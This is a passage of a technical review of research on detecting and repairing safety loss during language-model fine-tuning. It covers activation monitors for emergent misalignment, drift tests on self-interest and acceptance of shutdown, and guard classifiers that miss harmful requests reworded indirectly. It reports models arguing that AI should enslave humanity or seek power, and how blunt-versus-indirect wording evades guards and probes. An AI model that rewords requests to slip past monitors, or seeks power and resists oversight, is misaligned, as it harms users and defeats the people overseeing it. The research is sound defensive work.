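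Researchers often carry out steps 1 to 4, usually on runs that have already finished. Step 5 has less evidence behind it. Researchers have identified safe checkpoints in hindsight and repaired finished models, but no published trial seems to have used checkpoint tests to decide whether a run should continue. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeTune, a software library that covers most of the procedure. SafeTune can block the release of a model that fails set safety thresholds and can restore an earlier version, but the paper reports no tests of either feature.

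### Misbehaviour outside a guard's categories

In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow from narrow training. Their models, fine-tuned to write insecure code, even generated statements that AI should enslave humanity. Later studies produced the same effect with bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

A guard that screens for harmful compliance can miss emergent misalignment. The questions are often innocent, and an answer in which the model argues that it should have more power may fit none of the guard's harm categories. Researchers therefore use a judge that looks for more than harmful compliance. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) use GPT-4o to score how well aligned each answer is. They discard refusals, code and incoherent text,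 and count the remaining answers that score below 30 as misaligned. If more than 6% are misaligned, they label the checkpoint dangerous.

### Predicting misalignment from activations

Generating and judging answers at every checkpoint is expensive, so Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor that reads the activations of the model in training:

1. **Define seven directions.** The traits are honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they give the original model some system prompts that encourage it and others that discourage it. The difference between the average activations is the trait's direction d.
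2. **Measure the drift.** At each checkpoint, the model reads 115 neutral prompts without answering them. If h is its average activation at one layer, the drift along each direction is

drift = (h(checkpoint) − h(original model)) · d

3. **Predict the misalignment rate.** A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, turns the seven drift values into a predicted rate. The monitor flags the checkpoint if the prediction is above 6%.

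The monitor was fitted on 48 LoRA runs, covering four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four datasets. It was then tested on 36 runs with three other datasets. Checkpoints were saved every 10 training steps in these test runs, and 217 of the 468 checkpoints were dangerous.

| What the monitor reads | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Drift along the seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
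| Drift along one "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Drift along the main axis of change only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Total distance moved | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

To test whether the choice of traits mattered, Nghiem and colleagues tried seven directions unrelated to safety, such as humour and formality. The monitor missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints with these directions and 43.9% with random ones. It may not need all seven safety traits, since it missed only 2.8% with honesty alone, but Nghiem and colleagues give no false positive rate for that result.

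The 2.0% false positive rate makes the monitor look a little better than it is. One of the three test datasets, which consists of number sequences, never made a model dangerous. It supplied 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints and no false alarms. In the other runs, the monitor flagged 5 of the 95 checkpoints that were still safe, about 5%. But the models in all of those runs later became dangerous, so a developer might welcome an early alarm.

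A harder test is whether the monitor can tell harmful training from ordinary training on the same subject. Nghiem and colleagues took a dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each question. They fine-tuned every model on each version, so only the answers differed. The dangerous answers led to final misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, and the safe ones to at most 0.46%.

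For Llama, the safe answers still moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous answers did, so a monitor that measured only distance could easily raise a false alarm. The study's monitor predicted a misalignment rate for the safe version that was 21% of its prediction for the dangerous version, because the balance among the seven traits was different. Across all the models, it flagged 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones. The six it missed had true misalignment rates between 6.06% and 8.33%, close enough to the 6% threshold that noise in the labels could explain some of the misses.

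The monitor is less reliable outside the conditions in which it was fitted:

- **Full fine-tuning:** a monitor fitted on LoRA runs missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints.
- **A new model:** for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, it missed every dangerous checkpoint. After refitting on that model's own runs, it missed 16.4%.
- **A model that is already misaligned:** the monitor failed, and refitting did not make it reliable.
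- **Fewer harmful examples to learn from:** without the harmful-advice and extreme-sports datasets, it missed 68.0%.

The third failure matters to anyone who fine-tunes a model that someone else has already modified. Fitting the monitor also took 12 complete runs for each model, with the usual behavioural tests at all 156 checkpoints, so the monitor saves money only for someone who fine-tunes the same model many times in similar ways. A developer with only one run would do better to test its checkpoints directly.

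### Measuring drift at known doses

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) uses a model's answers to measure drift and asks how small a change such a test can detect. The test has 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model declines resources its task doesn't need, and 30 about whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six wordings. The test also includes 35 plainly harmful requests. A separate language model classifies the answers.

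To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned two models on 6,000 medical questions and varied only the share with subtly harmful answers, from 0% to 100%.

Kaplan first measured the noise by having each model answer every question twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero, but the measured difference on self-interest was typically about 3 percentage points. The smallest drift the test could reliably detect was about 3 to 11 points on self-interest, depending on the model, and 11 to 23 points on the harmful requests. This suggests that monitoring a run with a few dozen prompts could miss substantial drift. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers and at most 16% from the classifier, so adding questions would help more than improving the classifier.

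The table shows the percentage-point change in how often each model gave the aligned answer on self-interest, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice. Kaplan tested Qwen3.5-9B with step-by-step reasoning turned on and off. Llama 3.1 8B has no reasoning mode.

| Harmful share of the training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
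| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, a model trained on 75% harmful answers looked the same as one trained on correct advice, but the same model gave the aligned answer 30 points less often with reasoning off. In a separate experiment, also with 75% harmful answers, just 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the measured drift from 21 points to 5.

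The model doesn't seem to have been concealing bad intentions, since its written reasoning was aligned about as often as its answers. Possibly because the training examples contained no reasoning, they mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. A model can pass a checkpoint test with reasoning on and still behave worse when an operator turns reasoning off to save money. Kaplan recommends testing both ways.

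A single overall score can hide drift too. In a preliminary run on seven kinds of behaviour, training on harmful advice lowered Qwen's overall score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. But self-interest worsened by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, though the second figure was only borderline. If all seven behaviours counted equally, these two falls would lower the average by about 5 points, roughly that run's margin of error, and small gains elsewhere could offset part of that. Picking out the largest changes tends to exaggerate them, so Kaplan wrote new questions for these two behaviours. On the new questions, self-interest worsened by 12 points.

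A guard's overall flag rate has the same weakness because it averages over many kinds of harm. Reporting a rate for each category would reveal changes concentrated in a few categories, but each category would need enough prompts of its own.

Kaplan compares most models with one trained on correct advice, which isolates the effect of the harmful content. But training on correct advice also lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests relative to the original model, by 19 points for Llama and by 31 points for Qwen with reasoning off. These results are exploratory and come from only 35 prompts. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to compare it with the original, because a comparison with the correct-advice model would hide any safety loss that harmless data causes.

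Kaplan also took Nghiem and colleagues' activation readings on the same models. The readings moved steadily with the share of harmful content, even when Qwen's reasoning kept the change from showing in its answers. However, training on correct advice alone had already moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, without making Qwen's answers more self-interested. A reading for one trait is therefore not enough by itself to show that a change is harmful.

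Kaplan argues that the judge needn't be more capable than the model, because the judge's biases cancel out if they are the same before and after training. This is true if the judge's errors are constant, but not if its recall falls during fine-tuning.

### When safety falls

Safety can fall before the first scheduled test, as it did in Qi and colleagues' five-step attack on Llama-2. In Nghiem and colleagues' full fine-tuning runs, activation drift levelled off within 10 steps, so a first checkpoint at step 10 would have been too late to show it developing. Testing more often early in the run is a precaution that takes little compute.

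Other declines are slower. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct during fine-tuning on harmful data, and the model's attack success rate rose from 1.5% to nearly 100% within 20 passes over the data. The rate also rose during fine-tuning on maths and code data, though less steeply, while task accuracy generally kept improving. Several defences, including LISA, delayed the rise but did not stop it.

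In the runs by Nghiem and colleagues that became dangerous, only about four of the 13 checkpoints on average were still below the 6% threshold. A test of the finished model would have revealed the problem, but only after the developer had paid for the whole run.

Stopping fine-tuning early can avoid emergent misalignment while keeping most of the task performance. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code for 40 steps and looked for the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. It usually came between steps 8 and 24, when the models had learned 93% of the task on average. Stopping there would have kept at least 90% of the task performance in five of the seven runs that became misaligned, and 75% and 87% in the other two. However, the researchers picked these checkpoints after seeing the whole run. A developer would need a test accurate enough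 to recognise the last safe checkpoint during training.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In most of its runs, misalignment rose logarithmically as the training loss fell. On such a curve, cutting the loss from 0.2 to 0.1 adds as much misalignment as cutting it from 2 to 1. A small drop in loss late in training would therefore add more misalignment than an equal drop earlier.

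A safe result at one checkpoint is weak evidence that later checkpoints will be safe. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tests a method that prevents emergent misalignment by penalising changes in selected internal features. It worked for one pass over the data, but misalignment returned when training continued, even with the penalty still in place.

Researchers have looked for internal signals that change before behaviour does, so far with little success:

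- Nghiem and colleagues' monitor raised the alarm before the model became dangerous in 4 of 24 runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in 4. The average lead was 0.4 training steps.
- *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) tracked how much probability a Qwen model gave to words typical of safe answers. This probability and the model's safety score fell together.
- *RefusalGuard* (2026) followed the directions in a Llama model's activations that are linked to refusal. As it trained on ten harmful examples, the activations moved away from those directions while attack success rose.

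A signal that changes at the same time as behaviour is still useful if it is easier to measure. Nghiem and colleagues suggest that a developer could check the activations often and run the full behavioural test only when the activations look suspicious. Training loss is even easier to measure, but it also falls during harmless training, which helps explain why it was such a poor monitor.

### Repairing a model and testing it again

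If going back to an earlier checkpoint would lose too much task performance, the developer can try to repair the model. Seth and colleagues used SafeTune to measure the damage from one pass of LoRA fine-tuning on harmless data and compared repairs. Their main measure is the average share of harmful requests refused across seven test sets. The table gives the change in this average, in percentage points.

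| Model | Refused before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases, but the subject of the data didn't predict by how much. Training on code lowered the smaller Llama's refusal rate by 64.5 points and barely changed Qwen's. Results also varied by test set. After medical training, the larger Llama refused 79.5% of HarmBench requests but only 22.1% of AdvBench requests, so two developers who each used only one of these test sets could have reached opposite conclusions about the same checkpoint.

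Seth and colleagues compared three remedies. Task arithmetic is the fastest, because it edits the finished model's weights without further training:

repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + α × (safety-trained weights − base weights)

Here α sets the strength of the repair. Constrained retraining starts again from the original model with a safety term in the training, so it replaces the run instead of repairing its result. Unlearning trains the finished model away from harmful answers. These are the shares of harmful requests refused:

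| Fine-tuned model | Before repair | Task arithmetic | Constrained retraining | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Many of these models refuse far more than the originals, so they may also be refusing harmless requests. SafeTune can measure needless refusals separately, but this comparison doesn't include them. Capability results are complete only for the maths and legal rows. Seth and colleagues caution that a higher refusal rate alone doesn't establish that a model is safe.

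The results were less encouraging in their medical case, where fine-tuning a small Llama model on 8,000 consultations cut its HarmBench refusals from 87.0% to 57.5%. The best repair, SafeMerge, which adjusts the weights layer by layer, took 4.3 seconds and raised the rate to 72.0%, recovering about half of the loss. Accuracy on medical questions stayed at about its original level. Too strong a repair can do more damage. Task arithmetic at full strength left the model refusing only 13.5% of harmful requests and cut its medical accuracy to 20.7%.

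In a second case, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. General refusals fell only slightly, from 91.5% to 87.5%, while refusals of prompts that tried to elicit unfair lending decisions fell from 8.3% to zero. The original model had rarely refused those prompts, and all the percentages for them are consistent with a test of 24 prompts, in which case refusals fell from two to none. A better sign of harm is that the share of answers that used traits such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

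Repairing the weights and then steering the model's activations as it answered reduced that share only to 83.3%, still well above where it started. The repaired model refused 97.5% of general harmful requests, so a developer who checked only that figure would have concluded that the model was safer than the original.

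## Tests of guard models: which harmful cases they miss

A checkpoint test can't count harm that its guard misses. Developers usually measure a guard's recall on a standard set of harmful requests, many of which the protected model would refuse anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, instead measured recall on the harmful requests that a model answers, and every guard had lower recall on those than on the requests the model refused.

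### Recall on the requests a model answers

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and had a language model rewrite them so that each had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. In the example given to the rewriting model, the blunt version is a demand for a foolproof plan to rob an old woman, and the indirect one is a question about how a character in a story might quietly take financial advantage of an elderly neighbour. Two judge models checked that all three versions were requests for the same thing.

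Gemma 4 31B, with its ordinary safety training intact, then responded to each version eight times. A request counted as answered if at least one of the eight responses gave harmful help. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered at least one softer version.

Most of the softened requests were still unsafe for Gemma to answer. Two automated graders compared its answers with the original requests, and both found a harmful answer for 297 of the 344. Two people checked a sample of 200 answers and judged nearly all of them harmful.

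Karne set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary user prompts. These are the results for the indirect versions, with the number of newly answered requests that each guard let through in the last column:

| Guard | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Ratio | Passed, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 245 |
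| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 153 |

For gpt-oss-safeguard, the gap between catch rates for refused and answered requests is small when the wording is indirect, but with direct wording it caught refused requests twice as often as answered ones. The usual summary score, AUROC, doesn't show this problem. WildGuard had a high AUROC of 0.96 on the indirect requests, yet it missed more than half of the ones that Gemma answered.

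Part of the gap could arise because the requests Gemma answers are less severe than those it refuses, and the guards flag severe requests more often. Karne checked this by splitting the requests into eight harm categories. Averaged over the four guards, recall was still higher on refused requests in every category, though severity can vary within a category. With Qwen3-32B as the protected model, the ratios for indirect requests ranged from 1.0 to 3.4, and the best guard let through 195 of 470 newly answered requests.

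### Thresholds and calibration

Guards catch more harmful requests at a lower threshold, but how many more depends on the guard. When the false positive rate was raised from 1% to 10%, WildGuard missed 39 of the 344 requests and Llama Guard 3 missed 272. Even with WildGuard's improvement, the lower threshold would make drift harder to detect. To detect a rise in harmful responses from 0.5% to 2%, a guard that classifies responses with WildGuard's error rates would need about 3,800 responses per checkpoint at the 1% false positive rate and about 8,700 at the 10% rate.

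The threshold also depends on which harmless text the developer uses to set it. Karne set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless text from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, but the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. After Karne reset them to flag 1% of the second collection, Qwen3Guard let through 330 of the 344 requests, up from 245, and WildGuard let through 258, up from 177. A recall figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which harmless text the threshold was set on. For checkpoint tests, the natural choice is the reference model's harmless responses to the same kinds of prompt.

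Some guards are also inconsistent. Scores from gpt-oss-safeguard cluster so tightly near 1 that some verdicts at the threshold depend on numerical noise, and 17% to 25% of its verdicts changed from one run to the next. Karne took a majority vote over three runs. A developer who ran the guard only once per checkpoint could mistake this noise for a change in the model being fine-tuned.

Language may matter too. Only 46% of the WildChat prompts were in English, compared with 79% of the LMSYS prompts. All the harmful requests were in English, so the recall figures don't cover harmful requests in other languages.

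### The shared reliance on explicit wording

Guards and models seem to miss the same requests because both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne measured this inside Gemma with a harm direction, the difference between its average activations for harmful and for harmless prompts. The indirect requests that Gemma refused scored 3.1 on average, and the ones it answered scored 1.2, in units of the spread among ordinary prompts. Rewording the 344 requests from blunt wording to wording that Gemma answered lowered their scores by 3.8 units, although the aim of each request stayed the same. The same kind of measurement inside Qwen3Guard fell by 2.1 units on that model's own scale.

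The problem carries over to monitors that read Gemma's activations. Two probes and a version of Latent Guard, which classifies prompts by this kind of harm reading, caught only 21% to 24% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. They caught the ones it refused about three times as often.

To test whether wording affects a guard's verdict directly, Karne changed Qwen3Guard's activations while leaving the text alone. The change was the average difference between a request's indirect and blunt versions, added to indirect requests that Gemma had answered:

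| Change added to the activations | Requests flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| A fifth of the average difference | 57% |
| The full difference | 100% |
| The full difference, with the guard's harm direction removed | 85% |
| The full difference, computed from harmless requests | 96% |
| A random change of the same size | 26% |

The direction computed from harmless requests is the most informative, because it contains only a difference in bluntness and still made the guard flag nearly everything. However, this was one intervention on one guard, which may store information about harm in directions that the experiment didn't remove.

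### Why a second monitor adds little

A common response to an unreliable guard is to add a second and flag anything that either flags. Karne tried all 21 pairs of seven monitors. The best pair, WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, reduced the number of requests let through from 153 to 108, with a combined false positive rate of 1.8%, but gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 116 at the same false positive rate.

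Both guards needed stricter thresholds to keep the combined rate at 1%, and the pair then let through 163 requests, slightly more than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. All seven monitors together let through 184. Averaging the scores of the best pair reduced the number let through to 133, but no other pair's average beat the best single monitor.

The stricter thresholds are the main reason for the poor results. Karne attributes them to shared blind spots, and 15 of the 21 pairs did miss the same requests more often than independent errors would predict. But even with independent errors, the predicted figure for the best pair was 149, barely below the single guard's 153. A second monitor has to catch enough new harm to make up for its own false positives, and these monitors were too weak on indirect requests to do so.

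### What retraining gained and cost

Karne then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard to ignore wording, using 450 of the harmful requests for training and holding back the rest. After each version of the training, Karne reset the threshold so that the model flagged 1% of ordinary prompts.

| Training data | Recall on held-out answered requests | Harmless indirect requests flagged | XSTest safe prompts flagged | Average recall on 24 other test sets |
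|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests at three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a KL penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training on harmful requests at all three levels nearly eliminated the misses, but indirect wording appeared only in the harmful examples, so the guard began to treat the wording itself as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests at the same three levels largely fixed this, though the guard still flagged 9.4% of XSTest's safe prompts. Training for the last version added harmless requests with alarming words and penalised changes in the guard's verdicts on harmless text. This halved the rate, but recall on requests that use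 persuasion fell from 36% to 23%.

The guard would probably score below 89% on other data, because the held-out requests came from the same three test sets and the same rewriting model as the training requests. On the 24 other test sets, recall rose by only 11 points, and the guard still missed almost half of the harmful requests.

### From requests to a model's responses

These guards read only requests, and no customer had fine-tuned Gemma, so applying these results to fine-tuning is an inference. A guard that reads only requests can't detect safety loss, so its misses matter mainly when it filters training data or sets the strength of a penalty. In those uses, it is most likely to miss harmful examples that are worded indirectly.

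The results also suggest that a slight loss of safety is harder to notice than a complete one. A model whose refusals have weakened slightly would probably start by answering indirect requests, which guards miss most often. A model that has stopped refusing would also answer blunt requests, and three of the four guards flagged at least 94% of those. A guard that checks responses might do better in both cases, because the answer to a vague request can be explicit.

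*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) tested three guards that read responses: Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Beaver. GPT-5-Nano supplied the reference verdicts by applying a written safety policy to each prompt and response. The policy treats agreeing to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the response contains nothing explicitly harmful.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset, the recall of Llama Guard 3 and Beaver was about 12 points lower for responses that agree to a harmful request without giving usable details than for the kinds of harm their training covered. WildGuard, whose training covers such responses, caught 91% of them. The gap matters for checkpoint tests because a model that has begun to respond this way has already lost some of its safety.

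Recall also varies by harm category. In a separate experiment, Sandoval and Topcu measured how often Llama Guard 3 missed unsafe material in ten harm categories from another dataset, WildGuardMix, and found miss rates from 10.5% to 40.9%. Fine-tuning that shifts a model's harmful answers towards categories with higher miss rates would therefore lower the guard's recall.

### When the guard itself is fine-tuned

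Developers sometimes fine-tune a guard for a particular field, which can damage it in the same way it damages a chat model. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) trained three guards on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples and measured how often each refused 20 harmful prompts. They also tried a defence, FW-SSR, which penalises changes in the guard's activations.

| Guard | Refusals before | After Alpaca | After Alpaca with FW-SSR |
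|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 15% | 25% |

The test behind Granite Guardian's seemingly dramatic result is a poor measure of a guard. It searched the outputs for phrases typical of refusals, but a guard is meant to output a verdict. Before any fine-tuning, 90% of Llama Guard 3's outputs counted as neither refusal nor compliance, and its apparent improvement after fine-tuning was a difference of two prompts. The figures therefore don't show how far any guard's recall fell.

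A technical fault may also have caused the collapse. After fine-tuning, the distance between Granite Guardian's average activations for harmful and harmless prompts was 0.00, and several other measures were exactly zero. Hossain and colleagues take this to mean that fine-tuning destroyed the boundary between the two classes. But training lasted only about 190 steps at a low learning rate, and a numerical error in the saved model could produce the same zeros.

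FW-SSR first finds the directions that best separate harmful from harmless prompts in the original guard. During fine-tuning, it adds

penalty = Σ (weight × movement along the direction)²

to the loss, with larger weights for directions in which the activations are larger. The strength of the penalty rises when the task and the penalty pull the weights in opposite directions. This resembles a KL penalty, but it acts on activations instead of output probabilities.

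Karne's retraining experiments give better evidence that fine-tuning can ruin a guard, because they measure verdicts at a fixed false positive rate. One experiment retrained the guard on harmful requests in their original wording, ordinary harmless prompts, and 1,350 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. Adding such safe prompts is a standard remedy for false positives. Recall on answered requests fell from 24% to 4%, because most of the safe prompts were worded indirectly and the guard learned to treat indirect wording as harmless.

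A developer comparing checkpoints should therefore keep the same guard throughout, or rescore the earlier checkpoints after changing it.

### Correcting a guard without retraining it

Regime-Conditional Verification (RCV), the method that Sandoval and Topcu propose, leaves the guard's weights alone and corrects its verdicts:

1. The guard labels a prompt and response as safe or unsafe.
2. That verdict selects one of two probes. One has learned to recognise wrong "safe" verdicts, and the other wrong "unsafe" verdicts.
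3. The selected probe reads the guard's activations and estimates the probability that the verdict is right under the developer's policy.
4. If the probability is below one half, RCV reverses the verdict.

For example, if Llama Guard 3 labels a response safe and the probe estimates a 30% chance that the verdict is right, RCV flags the response. RCV needs a separate probe for each verdict because a wrong "safe" verdict is missed harm, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict is a false alarm. Separate probes beat a single shared one in all 60 comparisons.

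On PKU-SafeRLHF, the corrections had these effects:

| Guard | Verdicts that match the policy | Share of missed harm recovered | Harmless pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 86.4% to 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% to 8.0% |
| WildGuard | 90.6% to 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% to 6.7% |
| Beaver | 78.7% to 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% to 8.8% |

On WildGuardMix, RCV recovered between 29% and 55% of the missed harm. Some of the gain for Beaver came from flagging more content overall, since its false positive rate rose almost fivefold. However, a probe given only the guard's confidence score recovered less missed harm in every test, so the activations contain information that changing the threshold can't use. GPT-5-Nano supplied the labels for both training the probes and the main evaluation, which favours RCV, but checks against human labels broadly supported the corrections.

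RCV can also raise an alarm without new labels, by running a sequential test on how often the probes flag likely errors. Sandoval and Topcu held ten harm categories out of the probes' training and slowly added each to a stream of ordinary WildGuardMix items. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when 11.5% of incoming items came from the new category. It also went off in 14 of 90 streams with no drift. A standard statistical test on the guard's scores also detected the drift in all 100 runs, slightly later but with no false alarms.

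After an alarm, people or a language model label a few hundred new items and the developer refits the probes. A repair counted as successful if recall and false positives stayed within 5 points of their earlier values. Under the planned budget, 79 of 100 repairs succeeded, with a median of 600 labels each. But the refitted probes had higher recall than the old ones in only 44 of the 79, and the median change was 1.4 points. The old probes may already have met the standard for success in many cases.

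None of these tests involved a model in training. The drift came from adding recorded items to the stream, while fine-tuning changes how a model writes. An alarm that goes off only when about one item in nine comes from a new category would also be too slow to catch the small rises in harm that are hardest to notice.

### A separate classifier for each checkpoint

HyperSafe takes the opposite approach and adapts the classifier to the model that it protects. Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSafe*, argue that a general guard can miss failures caused by one particular fine-tuning run. Their method works as follows:

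1. Fine-tune a base model on 18 datasets, and for each resulting model train a small side network that reads its activations and classifies prompts as harmful or harmless.
2. Train a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, to predict each side network from the fine-tuned model's average activations on 50 prompts.
3. For a new fine-tuned model, collect the same kind of averages and have the hypernetwork generate a side network.
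4. Send prompts that the side network classifies as harmful to a refusal, and let the fine-tuned model answer the rest.

HyperSafe was tested on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B with 12 datasets that the hypernetwork had not seen. Fine-tuning had raised the average rate of harmful responses to between 19% and 31%, depending on the model and test set. HyperSafe reduced this rate to below 1% in every case. Generating the side network took less than a minute.

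These are strong results for a filter, but they don't show that each checkpoint needs its own classifier. Side networks generated for LoRA models worked equally well on fully fine-tuned versions, and the main comparison doesn't include a single side network shared by all checkpoints. The figures also need checking. Before HyperSafe is applied, the Llama model trained on ARC, a set of science questions, has a harmful rate of 41.7% in the main results but 8.6% in the comparison with full fine-tuning, although both appear to use the same test.

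Aliev and colleagues also compare HyperSafe with Llama Guard 4. They report that Llama Guard 4 misses 6.5% of AdvBench and 6.7% of HEx-PHI, while HyperSafe's figures are about zero. But the paper describes these numbers both as missed prompts and as harmful responses. If Llama Guard's figures count missed prompts, the comparison is unfair to it, because the fine-tuned model would still refuse some of those prompts.

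HyperSafe is less effective on fine-tuned models that differ from those used to train it. Leaving instruction-following datasets out of its training raised the harmful rate on new checkpoints from 0.05% to 4.88%. With HyperSafe, average task accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, but Llama's accuracy on news classification dropped from 94.1% to 90.6%, possibly because the side network refused ordinary articles about violence. A test of needless refusals would help settle this, but the results don't include one.

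HyperSafe also classifies only prompts, so it doesn't measure the damage to the model. If it misses a harmful request, that request goes to a model that may no longer refuse it.

### A harm reading that survives fine-tuning

Latent Guard uses the protected model's own activations, so it needs no separate guard model. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that activations at the last token of the user's request mainly reflect whether the request is harmful. Activations at the end of the prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the request, mainly reflect whether the model will refuse.

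The guard takes the activation h at the end of the request and computes

score = similarity(h, harmful average) − similarity(h, harmless average)

where the averages come from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It averages this score over the model's layers and flags the request if the result is positive.

To test whether fine-tuning would break Latent Guard, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to comply with harmful requests, using between 50 and 400 of them paired with harmful answers. The model began to accept harmful requests that weren't in the training data, but its harm scores for those requests hardly changed, so Latent Guard would still have flagged them. The harmful answers came from the model itself, after the researchers suppressed its tendency to refuse, so training on them may have disturbed the model's activations less than training on other people's text would. Zhao and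 colleagues claim robustness only to the narrow attack they tested.

Before fine-tuning, Latent Guard's accuracy varied by model. Among harmful requests that each model had accepted, it caught 93.9% for Llama 2, 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. Llama Guard 3 caught 45.5%, 37.3% and 59.4% of the same requests. In Karne's stricter test on Gemma, which held the false positive rate at 1%, Latent Guard caught 24% of the indirect requests that the model answered. If Latent Guard's readings stay the same after fine-tuning, it will still miss the requests it missed before.

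Latent Guard, like other probes that detect harmful requests, is unsuitable for detecting safety loss. Zhao and colleagues report that their refusal reading, a seemingly better candidate, also changed little under the same attack.

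## What fine-tuning services check in practice

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models can run a classifier on the customer's data before training and on the finished model's answers afterwards. OpenAI and Microsoft both document such checks. A failed check stops the job or blocks the model. STAR-DSS and adaptive regularization use a safety classifier's score to change the training itself. Neither company describes doing this or gives error rates for its checks.

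### Which services still take new jobs

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on July 2 from those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until January 6, 2027. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, including their fine-tuned versions, shut down on January 14, so a model trained on the last day would be usable for little more than a week. Reinforcement fine-tuning was available only for the reasoning model o4-mini, which has an earlier shutdown date of October 23, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

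Fine-tuning of OpenAI's models will last longer on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft plans to accept training jobs for GPT-4.1 until at least April 14, 2027, and to keep the trained models running until October 14, 2027. It gave new customers only until March 31, 2026 to start fine-tuning GPT-4o.

According to Tessl (2026), a software company's blog, Google still offers fine-tuning of its Gemini models through Vertex AI, and Amazon offers it for Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock. Customers who leave OpenAI can also train an open-weight model on their own machines. No provider then screens the data or tests the result, so the developer has to choose and run any guard.

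### One job from upload to release

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the stages of a fine-tuning job. A customer's log in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, shows the times for a real job that used GPT-4.1 mini.

1. **Upload (no classifier described).** The customer uploads a file of at least ten example conversations, picks a model and starts the job.
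2. **File checks (a classifier can act here).** The job began at 15:31:07, and OpenAI had validated the training and validation files seven seconds later. OpenAI can also reject a file for its content, but the log has no separate entry for that, so the seven seconds may cover only the file format.
3. **Training (no classifier described).** Training started at 15:31:17 and took about 47 minutes.
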